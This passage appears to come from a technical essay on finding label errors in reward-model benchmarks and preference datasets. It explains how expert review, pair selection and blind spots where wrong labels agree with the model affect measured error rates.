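Experts with enough time and tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter can label pairs that no program can check. Their labels are expensive, so benchmark builders often use them for only part of the data. Malik and colleagues checked every mathematics item in RewardBench 2 by hand, but for factual questions they used two language models and kept a response only if both gave the same verdict. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from 15 benchmarks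 to remove wrong labels and ambiguous questions. With the cleaner labels, they could see that leading models of the time still failed some elementary mathematics problems.

The error rate found by expert review depends on which pairs the experts receive and keep. Dropping every pair without a clear answer removes many near-ties and usually lowers the rate. Selecting pairs on which models disagree raises it. To measure the deployment rate, a developer has to draw pairs at random from deployment without dropping the difficult ones.

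Reviewing only the apparent errors saves a lot of work if label mistakes are random. In the first example, experts would check 680 pairs instead of 10,000 and find 190 of the 200 real errors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for reviewing the apparent errors first. It used language models to find wrong labels in the test set of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Models trained on preferences disagreed with 73% to 83% of the labels identified as wrong, so most wrong labels would show up as apparent errors.

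The remaining wrong labels agree with the model, so reviewing apparent errors never reveals them. In the blind-spot example, 100 of the 9,900 apparently correct pairs are confident errors, and a random sample of 300 apparently correct pairs would contain only about three of them. The experts should not see the original label or the reward model's scores, and they need enough time to check the facts. Otherwise, they may repeat the annotators' mistake.
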